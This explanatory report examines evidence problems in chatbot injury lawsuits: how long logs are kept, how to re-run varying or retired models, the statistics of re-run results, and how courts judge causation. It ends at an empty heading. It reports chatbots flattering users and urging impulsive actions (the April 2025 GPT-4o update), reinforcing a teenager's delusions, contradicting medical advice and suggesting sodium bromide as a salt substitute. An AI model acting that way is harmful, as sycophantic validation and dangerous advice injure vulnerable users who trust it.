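In an injury case, the injured person needs the whole history of one account. A random sample can show how often ChatGPT copies articles, but if OpenAI has 20 billion conversations, any one of them has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI's privacy objection is also much weaker when the user, or the user's estate, is asking for that user's conversations.

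### What companies have to keep, and for how long

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or sort emergency patients. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The provider (Article 19) and the organization using the system (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

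Under the 2024 text, the duties were to start on August 2, 2026 for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For most chatbot injuries the scope matters more than the date, because a general-purpose chatbot will usually fall outside the high-risk class even if someone asks it about medication. Article 12 also refers to "events" and does not expressly require the full text of a conversation.

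The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets companies use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. It doesn't specify a number of days. People can ask a company to erase their data, but the company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. Under Article 18, people can also ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a claim of their own. The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, so a bereaved family has to rely on national law.

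New laws on chatbots have done little to ensure that operators keep conversation logs. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports must not identify users, and the law does not require operators to keep transcripts.

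Companies therefore largely decide for themselves how long to keep conversation logs. Chatbot services generally keep an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it. OpenAI told the Manhattan court in May 2026 that it had a "30-day preservation period" even for data marked for deletion. As of late 2025, Anthropic also removed deleted chats within 30 days, but it kept chats for up to two years if it had flagged them for breaking its rules. If users let it train on their chats, it could keep that data for up to five years.

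People have much longer than 30 days to sue. Californians generally have two years to bring a personal injury claim, and for children that period usually starts when they turn 18. Someone injured at 13 could therefore sue almost seven years later. The EU's new product liability directive allows claims for up to 10 years after a product goes on the market, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear.

### Should companies keep logs longer?

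The argument for longer retention is that a right to sue is of little use if the evidence is gone before anyone sues. A family may take months to unlock a phone, and a patient may learn much later that a delayed diagnosis made an illness worse. The company controls the records and can delete them without penalty if it cannot yet foresee a lawsuit.

This argument is strongest for the system's state, because an injured person may still have the text of a conversation but almost never has the hidden instructions or filter settings. It is weaker for ordinary chats, which the company already keeps until the user deletes them. The dispute over the text is mainly about deleted chats and the temporary ones that some services offer.

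The principle of data minimization is a reason against storing everyone's deleted chats for years, which would reduce the privacy of hundreds of millions of people to benefit very few. Only 33 suits had joined the San Francisco proceedings by December 2026, while OpenAI has tens of billions of conversations. But the number of suits is a poor measure of the number of injuries, partly because people who lack evidence may never sue.

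The case for letting users delete their conversations is strongest when the user is a living adult, because that user is the one who loses out if the evidence is needed later. The case is weaker when someone else is hurt. Soelberg's mother, for example, had no say in whether his conversations were kept. A user in a crisis might also delete conversations to hide the crisis from family, and if deletion is permanent by default, the record that could explain a later death would be lost.

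The risk from a data breach grows with the number of chats a company stores. If people delete chats at a steady rate, a company that keeps deleted chats for seven years holds about 85 times as many of them as one that keeps them for 30 days. Deleted chats are also likely to be more sensitive than average, since people had a reason to delete them.

Keeping logs may also discourage people from asking for help. Someone with suicidal thoughts, or a student worried about a drug they have taken, might not ask a chatbot if the company will keep the question for years. Whether discouraging them would do more harm than good depends on the quality of the chatbot's responses, which is at issue in the lawsuits.

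These objections concern personal data, and much of the system's state is not personal. The same hidden instructions, weights, filters and sampling settings serve many users, so a company can store each configuration once and put a short reference to it in every log. It could keep those configurations for ten years with little effect on anyone's privacy. (Whether it should also keep the weights of retired models is a question about re-running them.) Memories and retrieved documents, however, can reveal as much about a person as the conversation does. The case for keeping all of them for years is weak, but 30 days is too short for many families to discover what happened.

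### Ways to keep less and still have evidence

A company could extend storage only for conversations its software flags as dangerous, as Anthropic partly does by keeping flagged chats for two years. Suppose 100 conversations in a million precede a serious injury, and a filter catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The company would keep about 10,000 conversations instead of a million. But it would lose the 20 that the filter missed, and the claimant may be alleging that the filter was at fault for missing the danger. A filter looking for talk of suicide might never have flagged the schedule for tapering off epilepsy medication. Flags can help a company decide what to keep longer, but an investigator should not treat the flagged conversations as a fair sample of the dangerous ones.

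Alternatively, the company could encrypt deleted chats and give the key to an independent body that releases it only under a court order. This would protect people against curious employees and some breaches. It would not satisfy someone who wanted their chats erased, and European law would still treat the encrypted copy as personal data. The chats that OpenAI set aside in 2025 are similar to such an archive, except that OpenAI holds them itself.

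Users could also keep their own evidence if the company offered a digitally signed download containing the conversation, the memories used and a reference to the stored configuration. Anyone could check the signature, and the company could keep its hidden instructions confidential unless a court ordered disclosure. This approach respects users' choices better than a central archive does, but few people will download evidence before they know they are injured, and after a death the file may be on a locked phone.

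Signed hashes would make such copies more reliable. Each time the chatbot responds, the company would calculate a hash of the record, sign the hash together with the time, and keep both after deleting the text. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a billion of them would fill about 32 gigabytes, less than many phones can store. If the user later produced a file with the same hash, the company could hardly deny having created it. If nobody had the text, the hash would be useless, because there is no practical way to turn it back into a conversation. A screenshot would not work either, because the hash can only be checked against the exact original file. The company should also add a random code to each record before hashing it, and store the code with the user's copy, so that outsiders can't guess short texts and test them against the hash.

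These measures work better if someone can stop deletion quickly. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. A company could then pause deletion for one account when a relative or coroner reports a death, without changing other users' settings. If the company also waited a few months before permanently deleting logs and kept configurations for longer, this would probably meet the needs of most injury claims. It would not help people who discover their injury years later and have no copy of their conversations.

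### Models that leave the developer no log

All of this assumes that the company runs the model. If a developer releases an open-weight model, others can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, and the developer has no record of the responses they receive.

Ramakrishnan argues that the causation requirement can reward developers for releasing a model's weights openly. If a malicious actor uses an open model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model it was, whereas a developer that provided access through its own servers could have logged the use. Open release carries a greater risk of misuse, but it also makes a successful lawsuit less likely. On his account, a negligence rule partly offsets this incentive, because a court may find that releasing the weights was itself careless. Strict liability does not offset it, because the developer's care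 makes no difference to whether it is liable.

The incentive is probably weaker when the injured person was the user. Someone who ran the model at home may have the program, the settings and the whole conversation on a laptop, which is more than most ChatGPT users have. The published weights can also be tested as long as someone keeps a copy. The problem is more serious when the victim took no part in the conversation, or when an app operator ran the model and kept nothing.

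A detailed conversation log can help a claimant prove causation. It can also clear a company that runs its own model, by showing that the model gave a proper warning or that the user had acted before the model responded. But if the company expects its logs to hurt it more often than they help, it has a financial reason to keep them only as long as the law requires.

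## Re-running a model that varies and may have been withdrawn

When nobody has the conversation log, an investigator can ask the chatbot a similar question and see how it responds. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes doctors trying this after a poisoning.

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department, worried that a neighbor was poisoning him. During his first day in the hospital, he began to hallucinate. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which can cause psychosis. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal maximum. As he recovered, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced salt with sodium bromide from the internet for three months.

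The doctors did not have the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. Based on the dates, they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The response included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

The re-run makes the man's account more believable, because at least one candidate version could suggest bromide as a substitute for chloride, but it does not establish that he received such a response. The doctors did not report how many times they asked, so we cannot tell how often bromide came up. They also did not report testing version 4.0. They asked about chloride in general, while he was thinking about food. By their account, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The re-run cannot show whether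 he misapplied accurate chemistry about cleaning products or read dangerous advice about diet.

Eichenberger and colleagues concluded that they could never know for certain what ChatGPT's output was. That may be too pessimistic, since the text may still have been in the man's account. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms telling users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information, but those terms have no bearing on what the chatbot wrote.

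### Why a re-run can differ from the original

A re-run can differ because of sampling, small differences in the computer's arithmetic, a changed context or a changed version.

In sampling, the software makes random draws with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI lets developers set a seed and gives them a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice when the system has changed. An investigator who does not know the original seed cannot repeat the original draw and has to run the model many times to estimate how likely the response was.

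Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, so the expert would be testing a version that the injured man never used. In the painkiller example, the software would produce "No" every time, and the test would miss the 8% of responses that begin with "Yes".

Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 does the same. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model does billions of calculations for each token, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks.

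Engineers often blamed this variation on graphics chips doing many sums at once. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this explanation was incomplete, because a chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same answer. The main cause is other users' traffic, because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. Slides from UNC Charlotte summarize the lab's test, in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 runs matched.

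LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built this fix into SGLang, a program for running models. An expert also needs to match the original hardware and number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results varied substantially across these combinations in a common 16-bit format but hardly at all in a 32-bit one.

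These differences matter a lot for reproducing an exact text, but usually much less for estimating how often a model gives dangerous advice. In the painkiller example, if rounding raised the score for "Yes" by 0.01, the probability of "Yes" would rise from 8.1% to 8.2%.

Changes in context can have larger effects. A new account has none of the user's saved memories or earlier messages. If the log survives, the expert should give the model the recorded conversation up to the disputed response and have it generate only that response. If the expert types in the user's messages one by one, the model will generate a new response to each, and by the tenth message the user's words may no longer fit the conversation. A claim about a pattern over months may require simulating the user, but the result then depends on guesses about what that person would have written.

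A dispute over software that scored Houston teachers shows how missing inputs can prevent a successful re-run. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) report in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that the teachers' expert saw much more of the code than a teacher could, but could not reproduce the scores. Each score depended on data about other teachers and students across the state. An expert who has a chatbot's weights but not its hidden instructions or the user's memories faces a similar problem.

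### A version that lasted five days

Changes to the model are the hardest problem, because the company may not announce them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. The table shows what a ChatGPT user who chose GPT-4o could have received.

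| Date in 2025 | Version behind the name "GPT-4o" |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | The earlier version, except for a few users in a trial of the update |
| April 24 to 25 | Either one, as OpenAI rolled out the update |
| April 25 to 27 | The update |
| Late on April 27 to April 28 | The update, with new hidden instructions to reduce the flattery |
| April 28 to 29 | Either one, as OpenAI restored the earlier version |
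| After the rollback | The earlier version again |

Someone who tested GPT-4o on April 23 and again on May 1 would probably have found no difference, and could have missed that OpenAI had released and withdrawn an update in between. On the days of the rollout and rollback, even the exact date does not identify the version. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Claimants in the San Francisco suits may therefore need separate evidence for different weeks.

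OpenAI's tests before the release missed the model's flattery. The standard evaluations generally looked good and trial users seemed to like the update, but no evaluation specifically measured flattery. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. A court's expert could likewise run thousands of tests and miss the behavior at issue because none of them measured it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Developers could still use some versions through the API, which lets their own programs send requests to a model. OpenAI plans to remove the two remaining dated versions of the main GPT-4o model from the API on January 14, 2027, three months after it gave notice. Those versions date from August and November 2024, so neither can substitute for the April 2025 update. OpenAI can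 remove newer models from ChatGPT even faster. It removed GPT-5.1, whose dated API version is from November 2025, on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Detecting changes nobody announced

An investigator can use statistics to detect whether the model behind an API has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 API services every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested one token and the probabilities the model assigned to the leading candidates. Rounding makes those probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only changes far outside the usual range.

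They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. Of the four companies they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Almost all the changes involved open-weight models, so even a model with published weights may behave differently from month to month when a hosting company runs it. The services averaged 0.86 changes each per year. At that rate, a service would change about 1.7 times in the two years Californians generally have to bring an injury claim.

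The method costs about 14 cents a year for each service, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. It also cannot identify what changed, since either a new system prompt or a new chip can trigger a detection.

Other methods need only the text of a model's responses. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model will visibly shift how often each appears. *You've Changed* (2025) compares collections of text from different dates, and proposes that developers share the work through public "observatories". Both methods require someone to have collected responses before the change. People investigating an injury usually arrive afterwards, so they would benefit from an independent archive.

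An expert who has a copy of the weights can use the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) to check whether an online service behaves like that copy. The test's questions look like ordinary traffic, so a company would find it hard to recognize them and switch to a better-behaved model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check the log itself. If the company recorded the seed, the expert can run the claimed version with the same seed and see whether it would have produced the logged tokens. A different model causes many more mismatches than the occasional ones caused by rounding. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly that a company had compressed the model's weights to save money.

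### Keeping the weights of retired models

None of this helps if the company has deleted the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI tells developers that they may sometimes be able to pay for continued access to a retired model. This implies that OpenAI keeps some old weights, but does not commit it to keeping any particular version.

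Anthropic's reasons for promising to keep model weights include research on past models, the attachment some users feel to them, and the possibility that the models' own welfare matters. It does not mention lawsuits. The promise leaves gaps for an injured person because Anthropic did not promise to keep the hidden instructions and filters that were also part of each version, or to let outsiders run the models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not commit to doing the same for other models.

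Keeping models running for the public is expensive, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. But a court only needs the company to be able to restart one version for a few days, with the settings from the date of the injury. The company could do this if it kept the weights and configuration for as long as people can sue. Anthropic calls storing the weights a low-cost step.

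### How much a clean re-run proves

Suppose an expert runs the right version 100 times with the right context and gets no harmful response. The company will argue that the claimant must be mistaken. But if the true rate were 3%, the expert would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 100 safe responses (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The result therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3%. In general, after *n* runs with no harmful response,

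95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a single harmful response.

Rates that low still matter for a popular product. If 10 million people have similar conversations and 1 in 100,000 gets the harmful response, about 100 people will receive it. An expert who runs the model 100 times has only a 0.1% chance of seeing it. The people who received it are also much more likely than other users to end up in court. If none of the expert's 100 runs produces the harmful response, that is good evidence against a claim that the model usually behaved this way, but very weak evidence that it never did.

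### Combining the re-run with the claimant's account

A claimant's own account is evidence too, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, can combine it with the re-runs. Assume that a claimant reports the harmful response with probability 0.9 if it occurred and 0.05 if it did not. Let *r* be the share of re-runs that produce it, and treat *r* as the probability that it occurred before anyone hears from the claimant. Then

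probability that it occurred, given the report = 0.9*r* ÷ (0.9*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*))

If 1% of re-runs produce a harmful response, the probability that the claimant received one is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or about 15%. If 30% do, it is about 89%. The probability passes 50%, the usual standard of proof in a civil case, once the re-run rate exceeds about 5.3%. A harmful response can therefore be probable in the claimant's case even if the model rarely gives one. If the expert saw no harmful response in 100 runs, any rate up to about 3% remains plausible, and the probability that the claimant received one could be as high as 36%.

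The result is very sensitive to how often people would report such a response wrongly.

| Chance of a mistaken or false report | Re-run rate of 1% | Re-run rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 65% | 99% |
| 5% | 15% | 89% |
| 20% | 4% | 66% |

Nobody has measured this chance for injured chatbot users, but it probably depends on the details. A person is unlikely to have invented a suggestion as odd as sodium bromide, especially if the model turns out to produce it. They could easily misremember a warning as encouragement, though. A screenshot, or a message sent to a friend that day, would make a mistaken report less likely. A claimant who first mentioned the chatbot after reading about other people's lawsuits would be less convincing.

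The calculation also assumes that the expert tested the right version, and in the bromide case there were two candidates. Suppose, using invented rates, that GPT-3.5 gave the response 30% of the time and GPT-4 gave it 1% of the time, and that the man was equally likely to have used either. The average rate would be 15.5% and the probability about 77%. A similar calculation lets a court use re-runs without first settling which version responded.

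A man who spends three months on a dietary experiment may ask about it many times. If the harmful response appears 1% of the time, asking 20 times gives him an 18% chance of getting it at least once, which raises the probability from 15% to 80%. This assumes the responses are independent, which they may not be within one conversation.

The most difficult assumption is that the re-run rate applies to the claimant. Re-runs measure how often the response occurs among everyone who has this kind of conversation, but the claimant belongs to the much smaller group who were then hurt. If bad advice leads people to hurt themselves, a larger share of that group will have received it. For example, if people who receive the response are 50 times as likely to suffer the injury as people who don't, and the re-run rate is 1%, the probability that an injured claimant received it is about 34% before considering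 the claimant's account and 90% after.

A company could reasonably object that the factor of 50 in this last step assumes the response has a strong effect on people, which is usually in dispute. A claimant who uses the injury as evidence that the response occurred cannot count the same injury again as evidence that the response caused it. It is safer to calculate the probability without this factor first, and to use the factor only if independent research supports it.

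### A protocol for a court's expert

Lawyers have an incentive to report only the re-runs that help them. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, the plaintiffs' lawyers tested ChatGPT before suing. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* explains that they had to disclose all the prompts and outputs behind the positive results cited in the complaint. They could keep the negative results secret because the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking. If a model gives a particular response 1% of the time, a lawyer who runs the prompt 300 times can expect to get it about three times. Reporting only those three runs would hide how rare the response is.

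The New York Times faces a similar dispute over an exhibit of copied articles. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the judge for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

A neutral expert could avoid most of these problems by following a plan that both sides see in advance:

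1. Ask the company at once to preserve the weights, hidden instructions, filters, sampling settings and serving software from the date of the injury. If it refuses, ask the court to order it.
2. Identify the version from the log. If that is impossible, list every candidate and explain how likely each one is.
3. Before running anything, write down the prompts, the number of runs and exactly what will count as a harmful response. Give the plan to both parties.
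4. Check that the restored system is the right one, by comparing it with responses that the company logged for other users at the time.
5. Run the recorded context with the original sampling settings, and start each run from a clean copy of that context. Record the seed and the full output every time.
6. Repeat the test with the uncertain parts varied, such as the wording of the question or the memories. If the result depends heavily on one of them, report that.
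7. Mix in responses from other versions, and have at least two people judge them all without knowing which is which.
8. Report every run, including the failed ones, with the rate and its margin of error.

If the claimant describes the response as common, 300 runs should be enough. If none produces a harmful response, the true rate is probably below 1%, and if the true rate is 30%, the expert will usually measure a rate between 25% and 35%. If the response is very rare, no affordable number of runs could rule it out, and the expert should say so.

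The expert should also keep copies of the results outside the company's systems. In the Times case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines for searching its training data, and the publishers' programs and search results disappeared from one of them. Cen and colleagues report that the newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. The Times had spent more than 150 hours on the work.

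Courts may not grant this much access. Cen and colleagues examined 24 proceedings in which criminal defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA mixtures. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one of the exceptions, *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court ordered production of the code under a protective order. The defense had asked for the version used in that case, along with its bug reports and change logs.

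Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. A company that will not hand over its model's weights could let the expert run supervised tests on the company's servers. The expert can measure how often a response occurs without a copy of the weights, so this should satisfy most claimants, as long as the expert can check that the company has restored the right version.

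### If the weights are gone

If the log survives, a party can use it to prove what the chatbot wrote without re-running the model. The missing weights then matter mainly for deciding whether a safer model would have responded differently.

If the log is gone too, other people's conversations with the same version may be the best substitute. Suppose that users ask how to replace salt in 1 in 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 20 million conversations, the size used in the copyright case, would then include about 200 in which users asked this. If the version suggested bromide 30% of the time, about 60 of the responses would mention it, compared with about two if the rate were 1%. Investigators could find more examples by searching all of that version's logs for the question, and they would see how the model responded to real users without having to reconstruct a context.

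The company's own documents can also show how a version tended to behave. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI admits that the updated model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". A claimant who used ChatGPT while the update was live could rely on this admission even if nobody can run the update again. The admission would not prove that the claimant received such a response.

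Tests of neighboring versions are weaker evidence. Versions from the same developer often behave alike, but the same version was in use immediately before the April 2025 update and after its withdrawal, and testing it would not have revealed the problem. An expert who has only a neighboring version should look for evidence that the relevant behavior did not change, such as release notes, internal test scores or archived responses.

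If the company deleted the weights after it should have expected a lawsuit, the court may be able to penalize it under the rules on lost evidence. If it deleted them earlier, and no logs or archived responses exist, the claimant's own account may be the only evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The man with bromism could use his blood test, and perhaps a receipt, to prove what he swallowed. To prove ChatGPT's part, he would have to rely on the account he gave from memory, while recovering from psychosis, of a conversation at least three months earlier.

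## Can chatbots cause this kind of injury, and did one cause this injury?

A company can accept that a conversation log is accurate and still argue that a chatbot's text does not cause psychosis or suicide, or that it did not do so in the case at hand. Courts have seen both arguments in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, and they usually consider them in that order.

*Epidemiological Uncertainty, Causation, and Drug Product Liability* (Goldberg, 2014) defines general causation as whether a product was capable of causing the damage alleged, and specific causation as whether it did so in the individual case. How hard general causation is to prove depends on how the injury came about. If a man took two painkillers together because a chatbot told him to, a toxicologist can say whether the combination damages the liver, and he doesn't need a study to show that people sometimes follow advice. If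 a woman says that months of conversation with a chatbot made her delusional, the chatbot is the alleged cause, as the drug would be in a drug case, and an expert has to show that such conversation can cause delusions.

### The proof for each step

The best evidence of general causation is a randomized trial, in which researchers decide by chance who receives the exposure, so that the groups are otherwise alike. Researchers cannot ethically run such a trial to find out whether something causes psychosis, so experts often rely on cohort studies, which compare how many exposed and unexposed people fall ill over time. The usual result is a relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among comparable unexposed people. Case reports, which describe single patients, can help researchers decide what to study, but they cannot show how many people would have fallen ill without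 the exposure.

A cohort study can also mislead if the people who chose the exposure already differed from those who didn't. Suppose that in a population of a million, 10,000 people are developing a psychotic illness that will put them in the hospital whatever they do. They sleep badly and feel alone, so half of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, heavy users will be hospitalized for psychosis about 8.6 times as often as other people.

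Statistical significance does not solve this problem. A *p* value below 0.05 means only that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong less than one time in twenty. As Goldberg explains, lawyers sometimes misread it as meaning that scientists are 95% certain of a causal link. The invented study above would easily meet the 0.05 threshold. To judge whether an association is causal, experts often work through the nine Bradford Hill factors, which include the strength of the association, its consistency across studies and whether the exposure came before the injury.

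To assess specific causation, an expert considers the person's dose, the timing and other possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she reached the hospital, so the dose was large and the timing fits. But she had also had cold symptoms and no sleep for a week, and she arrived with a fever and a racing heart, so doctors had to look for a physical illness as well. Her chat log could not rule out a physical illness, even though it is more complete than most claimants' logs will be.

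A chatbot may still matter when another cause is certain. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose mania followed drug use. The chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin treat the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. Under the but-for test, the man could still recover damages for any part of the episode he would have avoided without the chatbot.

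Courts require proof of general causation because exposure at the relevant time proves little without it. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, left the market after families blamed it for birth defects. Many of the mothers had taken it at the relevant time and knew of no other cause. But many birth defects have no known cause, and according to Goldberg, nobody established a scientific link to the drug. US regulators approved it again under a new name thirty years after its withdrawal.

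### Which experts the jury may hear

Before jurors hear an expert on causation, the judge decides whether the expert's reasoning is sound enough. In federal court the leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), itself a dispute over Bendectin. The Supreme Court told judges to consider factors such as whether others have tested the theory, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether scientists in the field accept it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering the expert must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the testimony is admissible.

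Excluding the plaintiffs' causation experts can end a large litigation before trial. Mondaq's *A Recipe for Exclusion* describes more than 100 federal cases in which families say that heavy metals in baby food caused autism and attention-deficit disorder. The judge in Northern California excluded their general causation experts. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* describes litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, in which a federal court excluded the experts, refused to let plaintiffs testify that the drug had caused their diabetes, and then gave judgment to Pfizer.

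Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California state judges exclude expert opinions that are speculative, rest on unsuitable material, or are not supported by the material they rest on, but judges may not choose between competing experts. A ruling in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) illustrates these limits with two appeals. In *Garner*, an expert calculated that a railway worker's exposure to diesel exhaust corresponded to roughly 2,900 to 3,900 extra cancers per million people. No study had linked diesel exhaust to the worker's type of lymphoma, but the appeals court let the expert testify, reasoning that "the first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose their day in court because the research is unfinished. In *Onglyza*, an expert relied on a single trial in which a diabetes drug seemed to increase hospital stays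 for heart failure. The trial's researchers had warned of a false positive, the expert conceded that the result could be chance, and he had ignored studies that found no link. The appeals court upheld his exclusion.

*Garner* matters for chatbots because most of the injury suits are in California's courts and the research is new. But judges can still exclude experts under the state test. In December 2025, a Los Angeles judge used it to exclude two experts in a baby food case, one of whom had based his conclusions on the other's, according to Mealey's *Experts Connecting Metal In Baby Food To ASD/ADHD Out In California Case* (2025).

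### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

No chatbot injury suit has yet tested these rules before a jury. The most similar completed trial concerned social media. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., said she had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively from age six. She blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications for her anxiety, depression and distorted body image.

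A federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl therefore separated the design from the content. Meta could be liable if infinite scroll itself harmed K.G.M., but not for the videos she scrolled through.

Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist, was the main expert on general causation. She reviewed the research and concluded that overuse of social media causes, or plays a substantial role in, depression, anxiety and eating disorders in young people. The companies objected that she could not name a study in which two groups saw the same content through different features. In her September 2025 ruling, Kuhl admitted nearly all of Bagot's opinions and excluded only those about the companies' intent and knowledge. Kuhl reasoned that if studies find harm regardless of what participants watched, this tends to point to the design as a cause.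 That inference is not very strong, because a study that ignores content cannot show whether the harm came from material that most users happened to see. But under *Sargon*, weaknesses of this kind are left to cross-examination. The companies could also question Bagot about a 2024 report by the National Academies, which found that the research did not support a causal effect on adolescent health at the population level.

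On November 5, 2025, Kuhl refused to decide the case without a trial. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) required little evidence of specific causation. For Snapchat, it was enough that K.G.M. had used the app and that Bagot thought its features could cause such injuries. TikTok's owner argued that K.G.M. was already ill before she joined. Kuhl left the jury to decide whether TikTok had made her illness worse.

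The trial went ahead against Meta and YouTube on negligence alone. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims because she considered the platforms to be services. In March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, a jury that was not unanimous found both companies negligent. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages, of which Meta owed 70%, and $3 million in punitive damages.

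In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jury found that YouTube's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." and that its failure to warn was also a substantial factor. The form did not require the jury to identify which feature caused the harm or which of her conditions resulted, so a later plaintiff cannot cite the verdict as a finding that autoplay causes depression.

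Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on June 9. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July. On appeal, a higher court may still reject her distinction between design and content.

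The second Los Angeles test case produced no verdict. MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one of the two plaintiffs during jury selection, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with both. Kuhl had ruled in April that the companies could present sensitive evidence of other causes, including sexual assault, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Claimants who allege psychological harm should expect to face similar evidence, and some will prefer to settle.

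### What carries over to chatbots

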